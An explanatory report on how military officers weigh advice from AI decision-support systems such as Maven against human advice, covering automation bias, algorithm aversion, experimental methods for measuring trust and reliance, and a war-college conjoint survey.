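# How Military Officers Weigh AI Advice Against Human Advice

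## What AI advice to officers is, and how trust in it can go wrong

Armed forces now give officers software that does part of the work of a human staff. It identifies possible targets, ranks ways of attacking them, and tracks fuel, cargo and aircraft. The officer decides what to do with the results. Only a few experiments, all recent, have tested how military personnel treat this kind of advice and whether they treat it differently when a person gives it.

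An officer in an air-defence post must judge whether an aircraft is hostile. Her screen shows its speed, height and heading, the pilot has not answered a radio call, and she thinks it is probably a civilian flight. She then receives advice that it is hostile, either from an intelligence analyst or from a program that compares radar tracks and images with stored examples. She can accept or reject the advice, and whichever source it came from, a mistake could kill the passengers of an airliner or the soldiers she is there to protect. The political scientists Horowitz and Kahn (2023) note in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that identifying aircraft is a job for fairly junior personnel, so the person weighing the advice may have only a few years' service.

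### Advice, autonomous weapons and the human staff

The program in this example is a decision-support system (DSS), software that gives a person information or a recommendation but leaves the decision to them. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Both could use the same image-recognition model. US commanders insist that humans keep the decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, DefenseScoop reported.

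That distinction depends on the officer's judgement. If she approves whatever appears on the screen, the system works much like an autonomous weapon with a delay. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, quotes Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House, who worries that approving targets "could end up just being a mere formality".

Before the software was introduced, people gave all of this advice. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) sets out the usual American sequence for planned strikes. A commander asks for options. An intelligence directorate builds a database of possible targets and a list of places that nobody may strike, such as schools. A specialist called a weaponeer matches targets with munitions, a lawyer tells the commander the consequences of a strike, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations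 staff write the orders for the units. Intelligence officers should also check old target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency against newer imagery, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. If the analyst is human, the officer in the air-defence post can also turn round and ask how he knows.

Software now helps with several of these jobs at once. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir develops for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes how it works. Computer-vision models search live satellite or drone video and put a yellow box around anything that resembles a target, and human analysts review the labels. The user then selects a target, and an algorithm proposes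 and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user can compare these options by time to strike, distance and fuel, and order the strike from the same screen. Maven also helps with course-of-action planning, which means working out and comparing ways to carry out a mission. Klare reports from a talk by the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, that Maven's suggestions include the direction of attack and the munitions.

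Public accounts disagree about how much of this advice comes from Anthropic's Claude, the large language model that Palantir added to Maven. Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to generate lists of targets ranked by importance. Defense One describes Claude as closer to an interface that coordinates the other models, and says it does not recommend targets directly. This matters for trust because a yellow box and a fluent paragraph may persuade an officer in different ways.

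Logistics gets less attention. During the war with Iran in 2026, staff at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built about 33 small tools inside Maven in two weeks, according to an interview with an official relayed in The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*. One tool summarised the previous day's aircraft and cargo movements in about 15 seconds, which used to take four to five people hours. Nobody outside the command appears to have verified these numbers. Other armed forces have fielded their own systems, including Ukraine's Delta, which combines battlefield sensor data, and the targeting software Israel has used in Gaza.

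American use of Maven grew quickly in 2026. The system had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior Pentagon official cited in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, including the reserves, according to Terrill (2026), *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Officials credit Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. CSIS notes that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with roughly 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 for the earlier cell.

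These figures measure speed and volume, and most come from people with a programme to promote. They do not show how often the recommended targets were right. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the Iran war when Al-Monitor (2026) reported on it.

### Trust and reliance

An officer's stated trust in AI advice can differ from her reliance on it, which is how far she acts on the advice in decisions an observer can see. A survey of attitudes alone can therefore misjudge her. Suppose a researcher asks the officer in the air-defence post how far she trusts the identification software, and she answers three out of ten. A minute later the software labels the aircraft hostile, and she changes her own identification to match because she has little time and trusts her own reading of the screen even less. A colleague who rates the software nine out of ten may ignore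 it because a friendly pilot has just seen the airline's markings on the tail.

Stated trust can mix two things that Horowitz and Kahn, following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, call trust and confidence. Trust is a choice to believe in a particular actor, often because of shared experience, while confidence rests on norms, tests and institutions. The officer may trust the analyst because they have served together for a year. Her belief in the software looks more like confidence in the people who programmed and tested it. If she rates each adviser seven out of ten, the two ratings may mean different things, and one bad night could lower them by different amounts.

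The aim is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the adviser is on the task at hand. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The figures are old, and CSIS reports that the system has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024. Still, they show why trust has to vary with conditions. An officer who trusts such a system equally in clear air and in fog is badly calibrated in at least one of them, even if her trust is correct on average. Human analysts also need checking, since they were wrong about one time in six.

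### Four outcomes of advice

Any single recommendation is either right or wrong, and the officer either follows it or rejects it.

| | Officer follows the advice | Officer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Justified reliance: she corrects or confirms her view | Missed help: the mark of algorithm aversion when the adviser is software |
| **Advice is wrong** | Error of commission: the mark of automation bias when the adviser is software | Justified rejection: her own judgement prevents the mistake |

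Automation bias means following automated advice more than its reliability warrants. Algorithm aversion means rejecting algorithmic advice that is as good as or better than the alternative, which is usually the person's own judgement. Air defence crews have made deadly mistakes in both directions. Some acted on a faulty automated identification. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected an automated identification that *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes as correct.

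One bad outcome does not prove bias or aversion. Suppose software identifies 90 aircraft in 100 correctly, and an officer would get 80 right by herself. If she always follows the software, she will accept ten wrong answers but still do better than she would alone. Calling that bias would be harsh. It would be bias if she followed the software despite having reason to doubt those ten answers, for example because they all came from a mountainous sector where she knew the radar performed poorly. Judging aversion requires the same care, since an officer who rejects a correct label because she has good evidence against it has made a reasonable mistake.

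Automation bias and aversion to AI are not opposite ends of one scale. Kahn and colleagues point out that strong automation bias rules out strong aversion, but that a person without the bias need not be averse. One officer can make both errors in the same week, accepting too much AI advice in fog and too little in clear weather, and appear balanced on average.

An officer who accepts a wrong label from the software might have accepted the same wrong label from the analyst. If so, she defers to advice in general, and removing the software would not help. Only a comparison between identical advice from a human adviser and an AI adviser can distinguish general deference from trust specific to AI, and much of the experimental work addresses this problem.

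The table also leaves out cases where the system gives no advice, so the officer has nothing to accept or reject. Acting on a wrong recommendation is an error of commission, while failing to act because the system gave no alert is an error of omission. An officer makes an error of omission if, for example, the software gives no alert as an attacking aircraft approaches and she takes this to mean the sky is clear.

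Something like this may have happened before the US missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. American databases still listed the site as a military facility. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on AI, particularly Maven, because they expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it. The evidence is second-hand, since the Pentagon has not released its inquiry. In March, officials had also told the New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. Human advice also failed in this case, because an analyst's remark about changes at the site never reached commanders. The analyst had recorded it in 2019 in a tool with no link to the targeting database,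 the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

### Should officers defer or resist?

There are good reasons to expect officers to defer to AI advice. Armies work through recommendations from staff and orders from command, and software that command has bought and issued carries some of its authority. Kahn and colleagues suggest that officers who need to decide faster may hand more of the decision to a DSS even when they know it makes errors. They also suggest that officers who know their own limits may overrate a machine that promises greater accuracy, and that many lack the technical training to see where it will fail. A targeting cell of 20 people doing the work of 2,000 has little attention to spare for checking. Better software may not solve this. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues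 cite, found more automation-bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

The opposite prediction is that officers will be wary of AI advice because they are responsible for what follows. An officer who fires on an airliner will answer for it, and she cannot share the blame with a program as she might with an analyst. Horowitz and Kahn summarise earlier research as showing that people grow more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise, and the stakes in such decisions are very high. Professional training should add to the caution, and so should the nature of the work. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* argues that military problems tend to be ambiguous and reliable data sparse, which are poor conditions for machine prediction.

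A cautious officer might distrust software in general, which is aversion, or learn when it fails and distrust it only then, which is calibration. Kahn and colleagues think that military training should reduce aversion, whether or not it also reduces bias, because it emphasizes using decision aids. Caution may also depend on what the advice is. People tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, so an officer might resist a program's "hostile" label but accept its "civilian" label.

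Most of what psychologists know about automation bias comes from people who are not soldiers, and researchers have disagreed about how much that matters. Horowitz and Kahn defended the use of civilians in 2023, saying they saw no reason to think the public would identify aircraft differently from the personnel who do it for a living, and that AI was too new for national security elites to have formed habits of their own. Their argument is fair for the perceptual part of the task but weaker for the rest, because officers are selected and trained for such decisions and are accountable to a chain of command, while a civilian who misidentifies an aircraft in an online survey loses nothing. By 2026, Horowitz and Kahn, working with Laura Resnick Samotin of the US Military Academy at West Point, were treating the difference as an open question and giving the task to cadets, who expect to use such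 systems in combat.

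## How researchers measure the weight an officer gives to advice

Researchers use four main designs to study how people weigh advice. In a conjoint experiment, an officer rates invented advisers or systems whose features vary at random. In a source-label experiment, two groups of officers read the same advice, but researchers tell one group that it came from software and the other that it came from a person. In the other two designs, the officer makes a decision or a numerical estimate, sees advice, and can then revise the answer. The designs measure different outcomes, such as a trust rating, an approved strike or a changed identification, so a result from one may not hold in another.

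### Rating random profiles: the conjoint experiment

Marketing researchers have used conjoint analysis since the 1970s to work out which features of a product customers value. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, adapted it for political science to solve a problem that also affects research on AI advice. If a researcher describes an AI adviser to some officers and a human adviser to others, and the first group reports less trust, the officers may dislike software or may assume that it makes more mistakes. Hainmueller and colleagues give the example of an immigration study that changed an immigrant's face, name and country of origin together. Readers could have been reacting to any of these, or to the education and religion they inferred from them.

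In a conjoint experiment on advisers, the researcher lists the attributes that might matter, such as source and accuracy, and sets the levels each can take. A computer picks one level of each attribute at random and combines them into a profile. The officer rates the profile or, in the choice version, picks one of two profiles shown side by side, then repeats the task with newly drawn profiles. Because the computer draws accuracy independently of source, the AI and human advisers have the same stated accuracy on average, so a difference in their ratings cannot come from a difference in stated accuracy.

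The choice version resembles a real selection, but it forces the officer to pick an adviser even if she would trust neither. Ratings avoid this problem. In *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), officers at two US war colleges rated their trust in nine random profiles of a military AI system.

The usual result is an average marginal component effect (AMCE), the average change in the rating when one attribute moves from its baseline level to another. For a level *l* and a baseline *b*:

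AMCE(*l*, *b*) = Σ [Ȳ(*l*, *a*) − Ȳ(*b*, *a*)] × p(*a*)

Here *a* is one combination of levels of all the other attributes, Ȳ is the average rating of a profile, and p(*a*) is the share of profiles with that combination. The sum runs over every combination. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains that when the computer draws each attribute independently, the formula reduces to the average rating of all profiles with the new level minus the average rating of all profiles with the baseline level.

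Each of those two averages is a marginal mean, the average rating of all profiles that contain a given level:

Marginal mean(*l*) = E[Y | attribute = *l*]

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Officers rate their trust in advisers from 0 to 100. Each adviser is either AI or human and has been right either 75% or 95% of the time. The four combinations appear equally often.

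| Average trust (invented data) | Right 75% of the time | Right 95% of the time | Marginal mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human adviser** | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| **AI adviser** | 35 | 65 | 50 |
| **Marginal mean** | 42.5 | 67.5 | |

With the human adviser as the baseline, the AMCE of the AI label is 50 − 60 = −10. With 75% accuracy as the baseline, the AMCE of 95% accuracy is 67.5 − 42.5 = +25. The size of the second effect depends on the accuracy levels the researcher chose, so these figures don't show that accuracy matters two and a half times as much as source. If the levels had been 90% and 95%, accuracy would probably have looked much less important.

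In the invented data, the AI label lowers officers' trust by 15 points when the adviser is right 75% of the time and by 5 points when it is right 95% of the time. The interaction is the difference between these effects, −5 − (−15) = +10, which means the label lowers trust less when the adviser is more accurate. *Prominence Perceptions as a Heuristic in Contexts of Low Information* (2023) describes the same subtraction for political candidates, comparing the effect of a candidate's income at high and low levels of public prominence.

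The same numbers give the gain in accuracy that would offset the AI label. On average, trust rises by 25 points when accuracy rises by 20 percentage points, or 1.25 points per percentage point. The 10-point penalty is therefore equivalent to about 8 percentage points of accuracy. Because of the interaction, this average is a poor guide to particular cases. Trust in the AI adviser rises by 30 points over the same range, or 1.5 points per percentage point if it rises in a straight line. To be trusted as much as a human who is right 75% of the time, the AI adviser must be right 85% of the time, a gain of 10 percentage points. To match a human who is right 95% of the time, it must be right about 98.3% of the time, a gain of about 3.3. The officers saw no adviser that accurate, so this last figure is an extrapolation.

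### Why an AMCE can change when opinions do not

An average marginal component effect (AMCE) depends on the baseline. Suppose officers give advice an average rating of 60 when it is attributed to an experienced analyst, 50 when it is attributed to an AI, and 45 when it is attributed to a trainee analyst. The AMCE of the AI label is −10 against the experienced analyst and +5 against the trainee, so a newspaper could use the same answers to report either that officers distrust AI or that they trust it. Researchers have good reason to publish the average ratings, called marginal means, as well, because they don't depend on a baseline.

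The AMCE also depends on the mix of profiles in the experiment, because it is an average over them. In the earlier example of the two sources, if 80% of the profiles describe advisers who are right 95% of the time, the AMCE of the AI label becomes 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × (−15) = −7. If 80% describe the less accurate advisers instead, it becomes −13, even though the officers' opinion of each adviser is the same. For an army that fielded only systems with 95% accuracy, the relevant effect would be −5, and the −10 from the evenly mixed experiment would be double that.

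An AMCE is also an average over people. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) derives it from the effect of an attribute on each individual. A figure of −10 could mean that every officer takes 10 points off an AI adviser, or that one officer in five takes off 50 and the rest take off nothing. The difference would matter to someone planning a training course.

### Changing only the source label

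A source-label experiment tests how the stated source of advice affects officers' responses. The researcher writes one scenario, such as a report that an unidentified aircraft is hostile, and makes two versions that differ only in whether the report comes from an AI system or an intelligence analyst. The researcher randomly assigns each officer one version. The officers then rate their trust or say whether they would fire. The effect of the label is the average answer in the AI group minus the average answer in the human group. Horowitz and Kahn included this comparison in their aircraft-identification experiment.

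Random assignment makes the two groups alike apart from chance differences, so a gap too large for chance must come from the label. Researchers have more trouble telling what the label means to the officers, since "AI" may suggest speed to one and a history of embarrassing errors to another. This problem led Hainmueller and colleagues to the conjoint. Stating the accuracy of both advisers helps, although an officer may believe a figure of 95% from one source and doubt it from the other.

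The result also depends on which human adviser the software is compared with. Officers may favor the software's advice more when the alternative is an anonymous stranger than when it is an analyst with ten years on the same desk. The scenario matters too, so an experiment about a well-tested system in clear weather is weak evidence of how officers would treat advice from a half-tested system in fog. Researchers can vary a second feature alongside the label, which makes the design a small conjoint experiment.

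Giving every officer both versions could distort the answers, though it might seem more efficient. An officer who reads the same report twice with one phrase changed will probably guess the purpose, and may answer as she thinks a professional should.

### Decide, receive advice, decide again

The third design observes reliance directly. The officer in the air-defence post sees an aircraft and identifies it as friendly or hostile. She then receives advice, and either confirms her answer or changes it. The researcher counts the changes:

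Switching rate = decisions changed after advice / decisions in which the officer received advice and could change her answer

The switching rate depends on which decisions researchers count. Suppose an officer identifies 100 aircraft and the advice contradicts her on 40 of them. She changes 12 answers, all among those 40. Her switching rate is 12% of all advised decisions, but 30% of the decisions where the advice differed from her answer. Published figures can be hard to compare for this reason. Kahn and colleagues report a switching rate for West Point cadets of 14% in their summary statistics and 6.5% in their discussion of the results, so the two figures presumably measure different things.

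A low switching rate can mean that an officer is stubborn, or that she is usually right and has little reason to change her answers. To tell these apart, researchers randomise whether the advice is correct. They can then distinguish an officer who follows good advice from one who follows any advice.

Some people also change their answers without advice. Measuring how many do requires a group that can revise its answers but gets no advice. In the aircraft experiments, participants who received no advice could not revise their answers, so the switching rates include an unknown number of people who would have switched anyway. The comparison between AI and human advice should still be valid, because such people ought to be equally common whether the advice was labeled as AI or human.

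This method has two further weaknesses. It counts an officer as unmoved if her answer stays the same, even if the advice reduced her confidence that an aircraft was friendly from 90% to 55%. It also requires her to answer before she sees any advice, whereas an analyst using Maven may see the yellow box as soon as she sees the vehicle. If people tend to defend an answer they have already given, the experiment will understate how much the software influences them in normal use.

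### Revising a numerical estimate

Numerical estimates can capture a partial change of mind. Suppose an officer thinks that an enemy column will reach a bridge in 40 minutes. An adviser says 60, and she revises her estimate to 50. The usual measure is:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Her weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. A value of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it completely.

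The formula can give extreme values when the first estimate is close to the advice. If she had started at 59 and finished at 62, the result would be 3, and if she had started at 60, the formula would require division by zero. Researchers usually set values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0. An average weight of 0.5 is also ambiguous, since all the officers may have moved halfway to the advice, or half may have ignored it and half adopted it.

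*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) is an early study that used this measure to compare algorithmic advice with human advice. In its first experiment, people guessed the weight of a 164-pound man from a photograph, saw the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. The advice was the average of 415 earlier guesses, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to other people or to an algorithm. Accurate final guesses earned entry to a prize draw. Later experiments used the same method for other tasks.

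| Task | Participants | Average weight when the source was an algorithm | Average weight when the source was human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecasting the chart positions of songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting whom a stranger would find attractive | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guessing a man's weight, with one other participant as the human adviser | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

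In every task, people gave more weight to the same number when they thought an algorithm had produced it. Logg and colleagues also invited 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction task, and the average prediction was the opposite, that people would prefer the human advice.

The human advisers in these experiments were other participants, alone or in groups, with no special expertise. Logg and colleagues accept that people may prefer a human expert to people like themselves, and that this preference may be stronger than any preference for algorithms. An officer who works with a trained analyst would be weighing the AI's advice against an expert's.

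People can give algorithmic advice more weight than human advice and still give it too little. If an adviser is about as good as the person receiving the advice, the best general policy is to average the two views, which means giving the advice a weight of 0.5, because their errors partly cancel. Guesses of 150 and 180 pounds, for example, would become 165. People typically move only 30% to 35% of the way towards the advice. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues described the human adviser as one randomly chosen participant and the algorithm as based on the estimates of 314 participants. They therefore put the ideal weight at about 0.5 for the person and 1 for the algorithm. The actual averages were 0.24 and 0.34, so people gave the algorithm more weight but fell further short of the ideal.

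### National security professionals and the cost of ignoring advice

Logg and colleagues also compared 301 members of the public with 70 US national security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors. Both groups guessed the man's weight and made three forecasts: whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, whether a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The researchers took the advice on the forecasts from a forecasting tournament and attributed it either to the tournament's forecasters or to an algorithm.

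The public again gave more weight to the algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to either source, less than the 30% typical in advice research. Because they also discounted human advice heavily, this was not algorithm aversion in the usual sense.

The researchers measured forecasting error with the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (certain and wrong). It adds the squared errors in the probabilities given to the event happening and to it not happening. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08. The professionals and the public were about equally accurate with human advice, but the public was more accurate with algorithmic advice. Logg and colleagues attribute this difference to the professionals' refusal to use the algorithmic advice.

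That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It rests on three forecasts, and on one of them the advice was bad. The tournament's forecast put the chance of cyber sanctions at 12%, but they were imposed on 29 December 2016, two days before the deadline, so the advice had a Brier score of 1.55. A forecaster who started at 50% and ignored this advice would have done better, scoring 0.5. Ignoring the advice would have hurt her on the Tesla question, where the advice scored 0.08 and she would again have scored 0.5. The effect of discounting advice on accuracy therefore depends on how good the advice is, and three questions are too few to establish how much accuracy professionals lose by it in general. The groups also differed in more than expertise, as Logg and colleagues acknowledge. The professionals were older on average, and 67 of the 70 were men.

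### Limits that these designs share

Conjoint and source-label experiments often record stated trust, which may not predict reliance. Kahn and colleagues measured both. In their summary statistics, cadets averaged 0.61 on a trust scale from 0 to 1 and comparable young civilians averaged 0.59, but cadets changed 14% of their identifications after advice, while civilians changed 23%. Logg and colleagues offer a possible reason why trust and behaviour differ. Earlier research found that people often stick with an intuition even when they admit that another answer is more likely to be correct, so an officer might sincerely endorse an adviser and still not act on the advice.

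Random profiles can be implausible. Lushenko concedes that his method could produce an AI system that relays communications and causes civilian casualties. He argues that odd combinations approximate the uncertainty of military planning. That seems generous, since an officer who finds a profile absurd may stop taking the exercise seriously. Hainmueller and colleagues prefer to exclude such cases. In their experiment on immigration, doctors and research scientists always had at least two years of college. But exclusions change the mix of profiles used to estimate each AMCE. For example, if only AI advisers can search a thousand images in a minute, the researcher can compare AI and human advisers fairly only at speeds that both could reach.

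Samples of officers are small. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a conjoint on how the public wants governments to regulate AI, had 14,239 respondents, while Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets. If 200 officers took part in a source-label experiment, half under each label, and about half of them approved a strike, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be roughly plus or minus 14 percentage points. An experiment of that size would probably miss a real difference of 10 points, so a finding of "no significant effect" would be weak evidence that the label has no effect. Conjoints get more data from each person by collecting several ratings, but nine ratings from one officer carry less information than one rating from each of nine officers, so researchers have to widen their margins of error.

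The West Point study surveyed cadets rather than commanders. They were in their early twenties, had not yet been commissioned, and typically finished the survey in 12 minutes for a small amount of course credit. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and with mid- and late-career officers. Experience could shift the results in either direction, since a colonel has seen more bad intelligence than a cadet but has also spent twenty years relying on a staff. War college students have that experience, but they use little of it when rating a hypothetical system in a survey.

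Most of these experiments also give participants no chance to learn how good the adviser is. Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments received advice without seeing the algorithm's record. Logg and colleagues describe earlier work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which found that people lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes and were more forgiving of their own mistakes. An officer who works with a targeting system for a year will see it fail many times. A single session can measure her initial trust in the system, but researchers need to observe repeated use with feedback to find out whether that trust becomes better calibrated.

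## Which features of an AI system raise or lower officers' stated trust

Senior US officers report more trust in military AI when it is precise, when a human shares control of it and when some authority regulates it. They report much less trust when it causes many civilian casualties. The evidence comes mainly from a conjoint experiment that Lushenko ran at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 and published in January 2026. He calls it the first experimental evidence of its kind. A major limitation for the study of advice is that no officer rated a human adviser and the prompt did not mention advice.

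### Who answered and what they saw

The US military will choose its generals and admirals from the officers who study at the two colleges. Most respondents were between 36 and 55 years old, and many had served for decades. Lushenko, who teaches at the Army War College, considers them a hard test because older officers who must manage new weapons may start out distrusting AI.

The sample was small. Lushenko reported nearly 100 good responses and more than 800 ratings in an earlier article about the same survey for the Modern War Institute at West Point. At nine ratings per officer, that means roughly 89 to 99 officers. He called them a convenience sample, not representative of the US military or of its Army and Navy. In 2026 he described them as representative of the officers at the two colleges, but a convenience sample is weak support even for that narrower claim.

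Each officer read the same introduction, which asked them to imagine a large war in which the US Army adopts "a new AI-enabled military technology against a peer adversary". A list of circumstances and outcomes followed, with one randomly drawn level for each of nine attributes. The officer rated their trust in the system from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), then did the same for eight more systems.

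| Attribute | Levels (baseline first) | Main result on a 0–1 trust scale |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Aerial, ground, space | No clear effect |
| Purpose | Strikes, intelligence collection, protection, communication relay | Intelligence collection +0.07, protection +0.05 |
| Precision | Moderate, substantial, maximum | Maximum +0.11 |
| Autonomy | Mixed (human and machine share control), manual, full | Full −0.09 |
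| Civilian casualties | 0–2, then higher bands such as 20–22 and 200–220 | Highest band −0.31 |
| Soldiers saved | 0–2, then higher bands such as 20–22 and 200–220 | More trust when the system saves more soldiers |
| Contribution to the mission | Medium, low, high | High +0.05 |
| Regulation | None, US, international | International +0.09 |
| Other countries using it | Saudi Arabia, Israel, France, Turkey, China, Russia | No clear effect |

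The effects are average marginal component effects (AMCEs), measured from the baseline level. Lushenko rescaled the five-point ratings to run from 0 to 1. The original scale spans four points from lowest to highest rating, so multiplying an effect by four converts it back. On the original scale, maximum precision raised trust by about 0.4 points compared with moderate precision, and the highest band of civilian casualties lowered it by about 1.2 points.

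Lushenko also tested how carefully the officers answered. He showed them one profile twice, before and after the other nine, and the two answers agreed 87% of the time. His limits on completion time were a looser check, because the one-minute minimum allowed an officer to spend less than seven seconds on each list of nine features.

### Sceptical officers, or mildly trusting ones?

Service members' average trust rating was about 0.65, or 3.6 out of 5, which is above the midpoint, although Lushenko concluded in a Modern War Institute article that they question the merits of working alongside AI. Fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59. Of the averages he discusses, only the one for systems with the most civilian casualties fell below the midpoint, at 0.47.

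The average also depends on the mix of profiles, and here catastrophic systems appeared as often as systems that harmed almost nobody. Officers would probably have reported higher average trust in systems that an army might plausibly buy. The 0.65 average is therefore a poor guide to officers' trust in any real system, and the differences between levels are more useful.

### Casualties and the mission

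Civilian casualties had the largest effect, but unlike the officers in this survey, an officer deciding whether to use a system doesn't know how many civilians it will kill. A low rating for a system that has already killed hundreds of people is mostly a judgement of the result, and a conventional bomb with the same record would presumably get a low rating too. Officers could learn about a system's precision, autonomy and regulation before using it, so these attributes are better evidence of what they would look for in one.

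Some officers said they compared the civilians killed with the soldiers saved. One distrusted any system that could cause one or two thousand civilian casualties to save at most two soldiers, but would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. Separate averages describe this reasoning badly because the −0.31 for civilian casualties combines systems that saved almost nobody with systems that saved hundreds, and an officer who thinks in ratios would treat these very differently.

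Lushenko tested some combinations of features. Officers gave lower trust ratings to systems that killed more than about 20 civilians, regardless of how much those systems contributed to the mission. He also reports that officers typically trusted only systems that made a high contribution and saved more than 200–220 soldiers, about the strength of an infantry company. That claim is hard to reconcile with his averages, because even the systems that saved the fewest soldiers averaged 0.58. He may be using "trust" to mean a rating well above the midpoint.

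He takes the weight that officers gave to civilian lives as evidence against scholars who fear that remote and automated weapons erode moral restraint in war. The result shows that these officers know and endorse the norm of protecting civilians, but a survey of this kind can't establish whether they would apply it with a target on the screen and a commander waiting.

### Precision

Trust averaged 0.59 for moderate precision, 0.62 for substantial precision and 0.70 for maximum precision. Most of the increase came between substantial and maximum precision. The margins of error for the first two levels overlap, so officers may not have distinguished between them.

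The officers trusted the more accurate systems more, which is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants officers' trust to follow reliability. It doesn't show how finely they can adjust their trust to a system's accuracy. If they saw only the words "moderate" and "maximum", one officer may have pictured 90% accuracy where another pictured 99%. One officer wrote that a strike system with no accountable human should be more than 95% accurate. Neither Maven nor the human analysts were that accurate in the Pentagon's 2024 data, although the officer's standard was for systems without a human in charge.

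The survey could not establish whether the officers' trust was calibrated, because the systems were hypothetical and had no real performance to compare with the ratings. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, and notes that some scholars call this "calibrated trust", although an officer's expectation can be wrong.

### Regulation

International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation, and Lushenko emphasizes it in his conclusions. However, trust averaged 0.66 for systems under US regulation and 0.67 for those under international regulation, a difference that was not statistically significant. The officers clearly preferred regulated systems to unregulated ones, but the evidence that they preferred international rules to American ones is mostly a written comment from one officer, who wanted international oversight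 to ensure compliance with international law.

The survey can't distinguish between two possible reasons why regulation would raise trust in a system whose precision officers already know. Officers may assume that a regulated system has been tested more, in which case regulation is a reasonable clue to reliability. They may also want protection from blame, as Lushenko suggests that broad oversight could spread responsibility when something goes wrong. If so, they would trust the system more, and be more likely to use it, without any reason to think it more accurate.

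Lushenko makes a similar argument about Congress, based on the finding that officers who endorsed congressional approval for military AI rated their trust 0.14 higher. But the officers reported this opinion after rating the systems and were not randomly assigned it, so the result doesn't show that a vote in Congress would change anybody's trust. The evidence is also statistically weak, since the difference is significant at the 10% level he uses but not at the more common 5% level.

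### Features that made no clear difference

Officers did not place more trust in ground-based AI. Lushenko had expected them to, on the theory that ground combat is vivid and leaders give vivid information more weight. He had also expected trust to rise when adversaries had adopted the same system, but it was about the same whichever country used it, even though nearly all the officers identified China and Russia as adversaries.

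An average effect near zero can hide opposite reactions. Some officers might see Chinese adoption as proof that the technology works and a reason to hurry, but one wrote that if China had the system, it might also have developed ways to defeat it. The survey could also easily have missed an effect of a few hundredths, because each country appeared in only about a sixth of the profiles.

### Autonomy and strikes

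Officers gave their highest trust ratings to systems in which a human and a machine shared control, which averaged 0.68. Fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59, and manually operated ones fell in between. Officers may have rated manual operation below shared control because they saw little advantage in an AI system with a human working every function, or because they remembered that humans also make mistakes.

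How much full autonomy lowers officers' trust may depend on the system's purpose. Lushenko reports an interaction of −0.12 between full autonomy and strikes, a figure that can be read in two ways.

The −0.12 could be the effect of full autonomy among strike systems alone. An autonomous strike system would then score 0.12 lower than a strike system under shared control, or about half a point on the five-point scale. If strikes were one of four equally common purposes, the effect for the other three would have to be about −0.08 to give the average of −0.09. The gap between −0.12 and −0.08 is small enough to be chance in a sample of this size.

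The −0.12 could instead be an extra penalty for strike systems. On the same assumption, full autonomy would then lower trust by 0.06 for non-lethal systems and 0.18 for strike systems. That would better fit the Modern War Institute article, in which Lushenko writes that trust falls sharply when systems carry out lethal missions autonomously. The first reading still seems more likely, because his baseline is a strike system under shared control. He reports similar figures for non-lethal systems under shared control (+0.10 for intelligence collection and +0.11 for both communication relay and protection), which make sense only as comparisons with that baseline.

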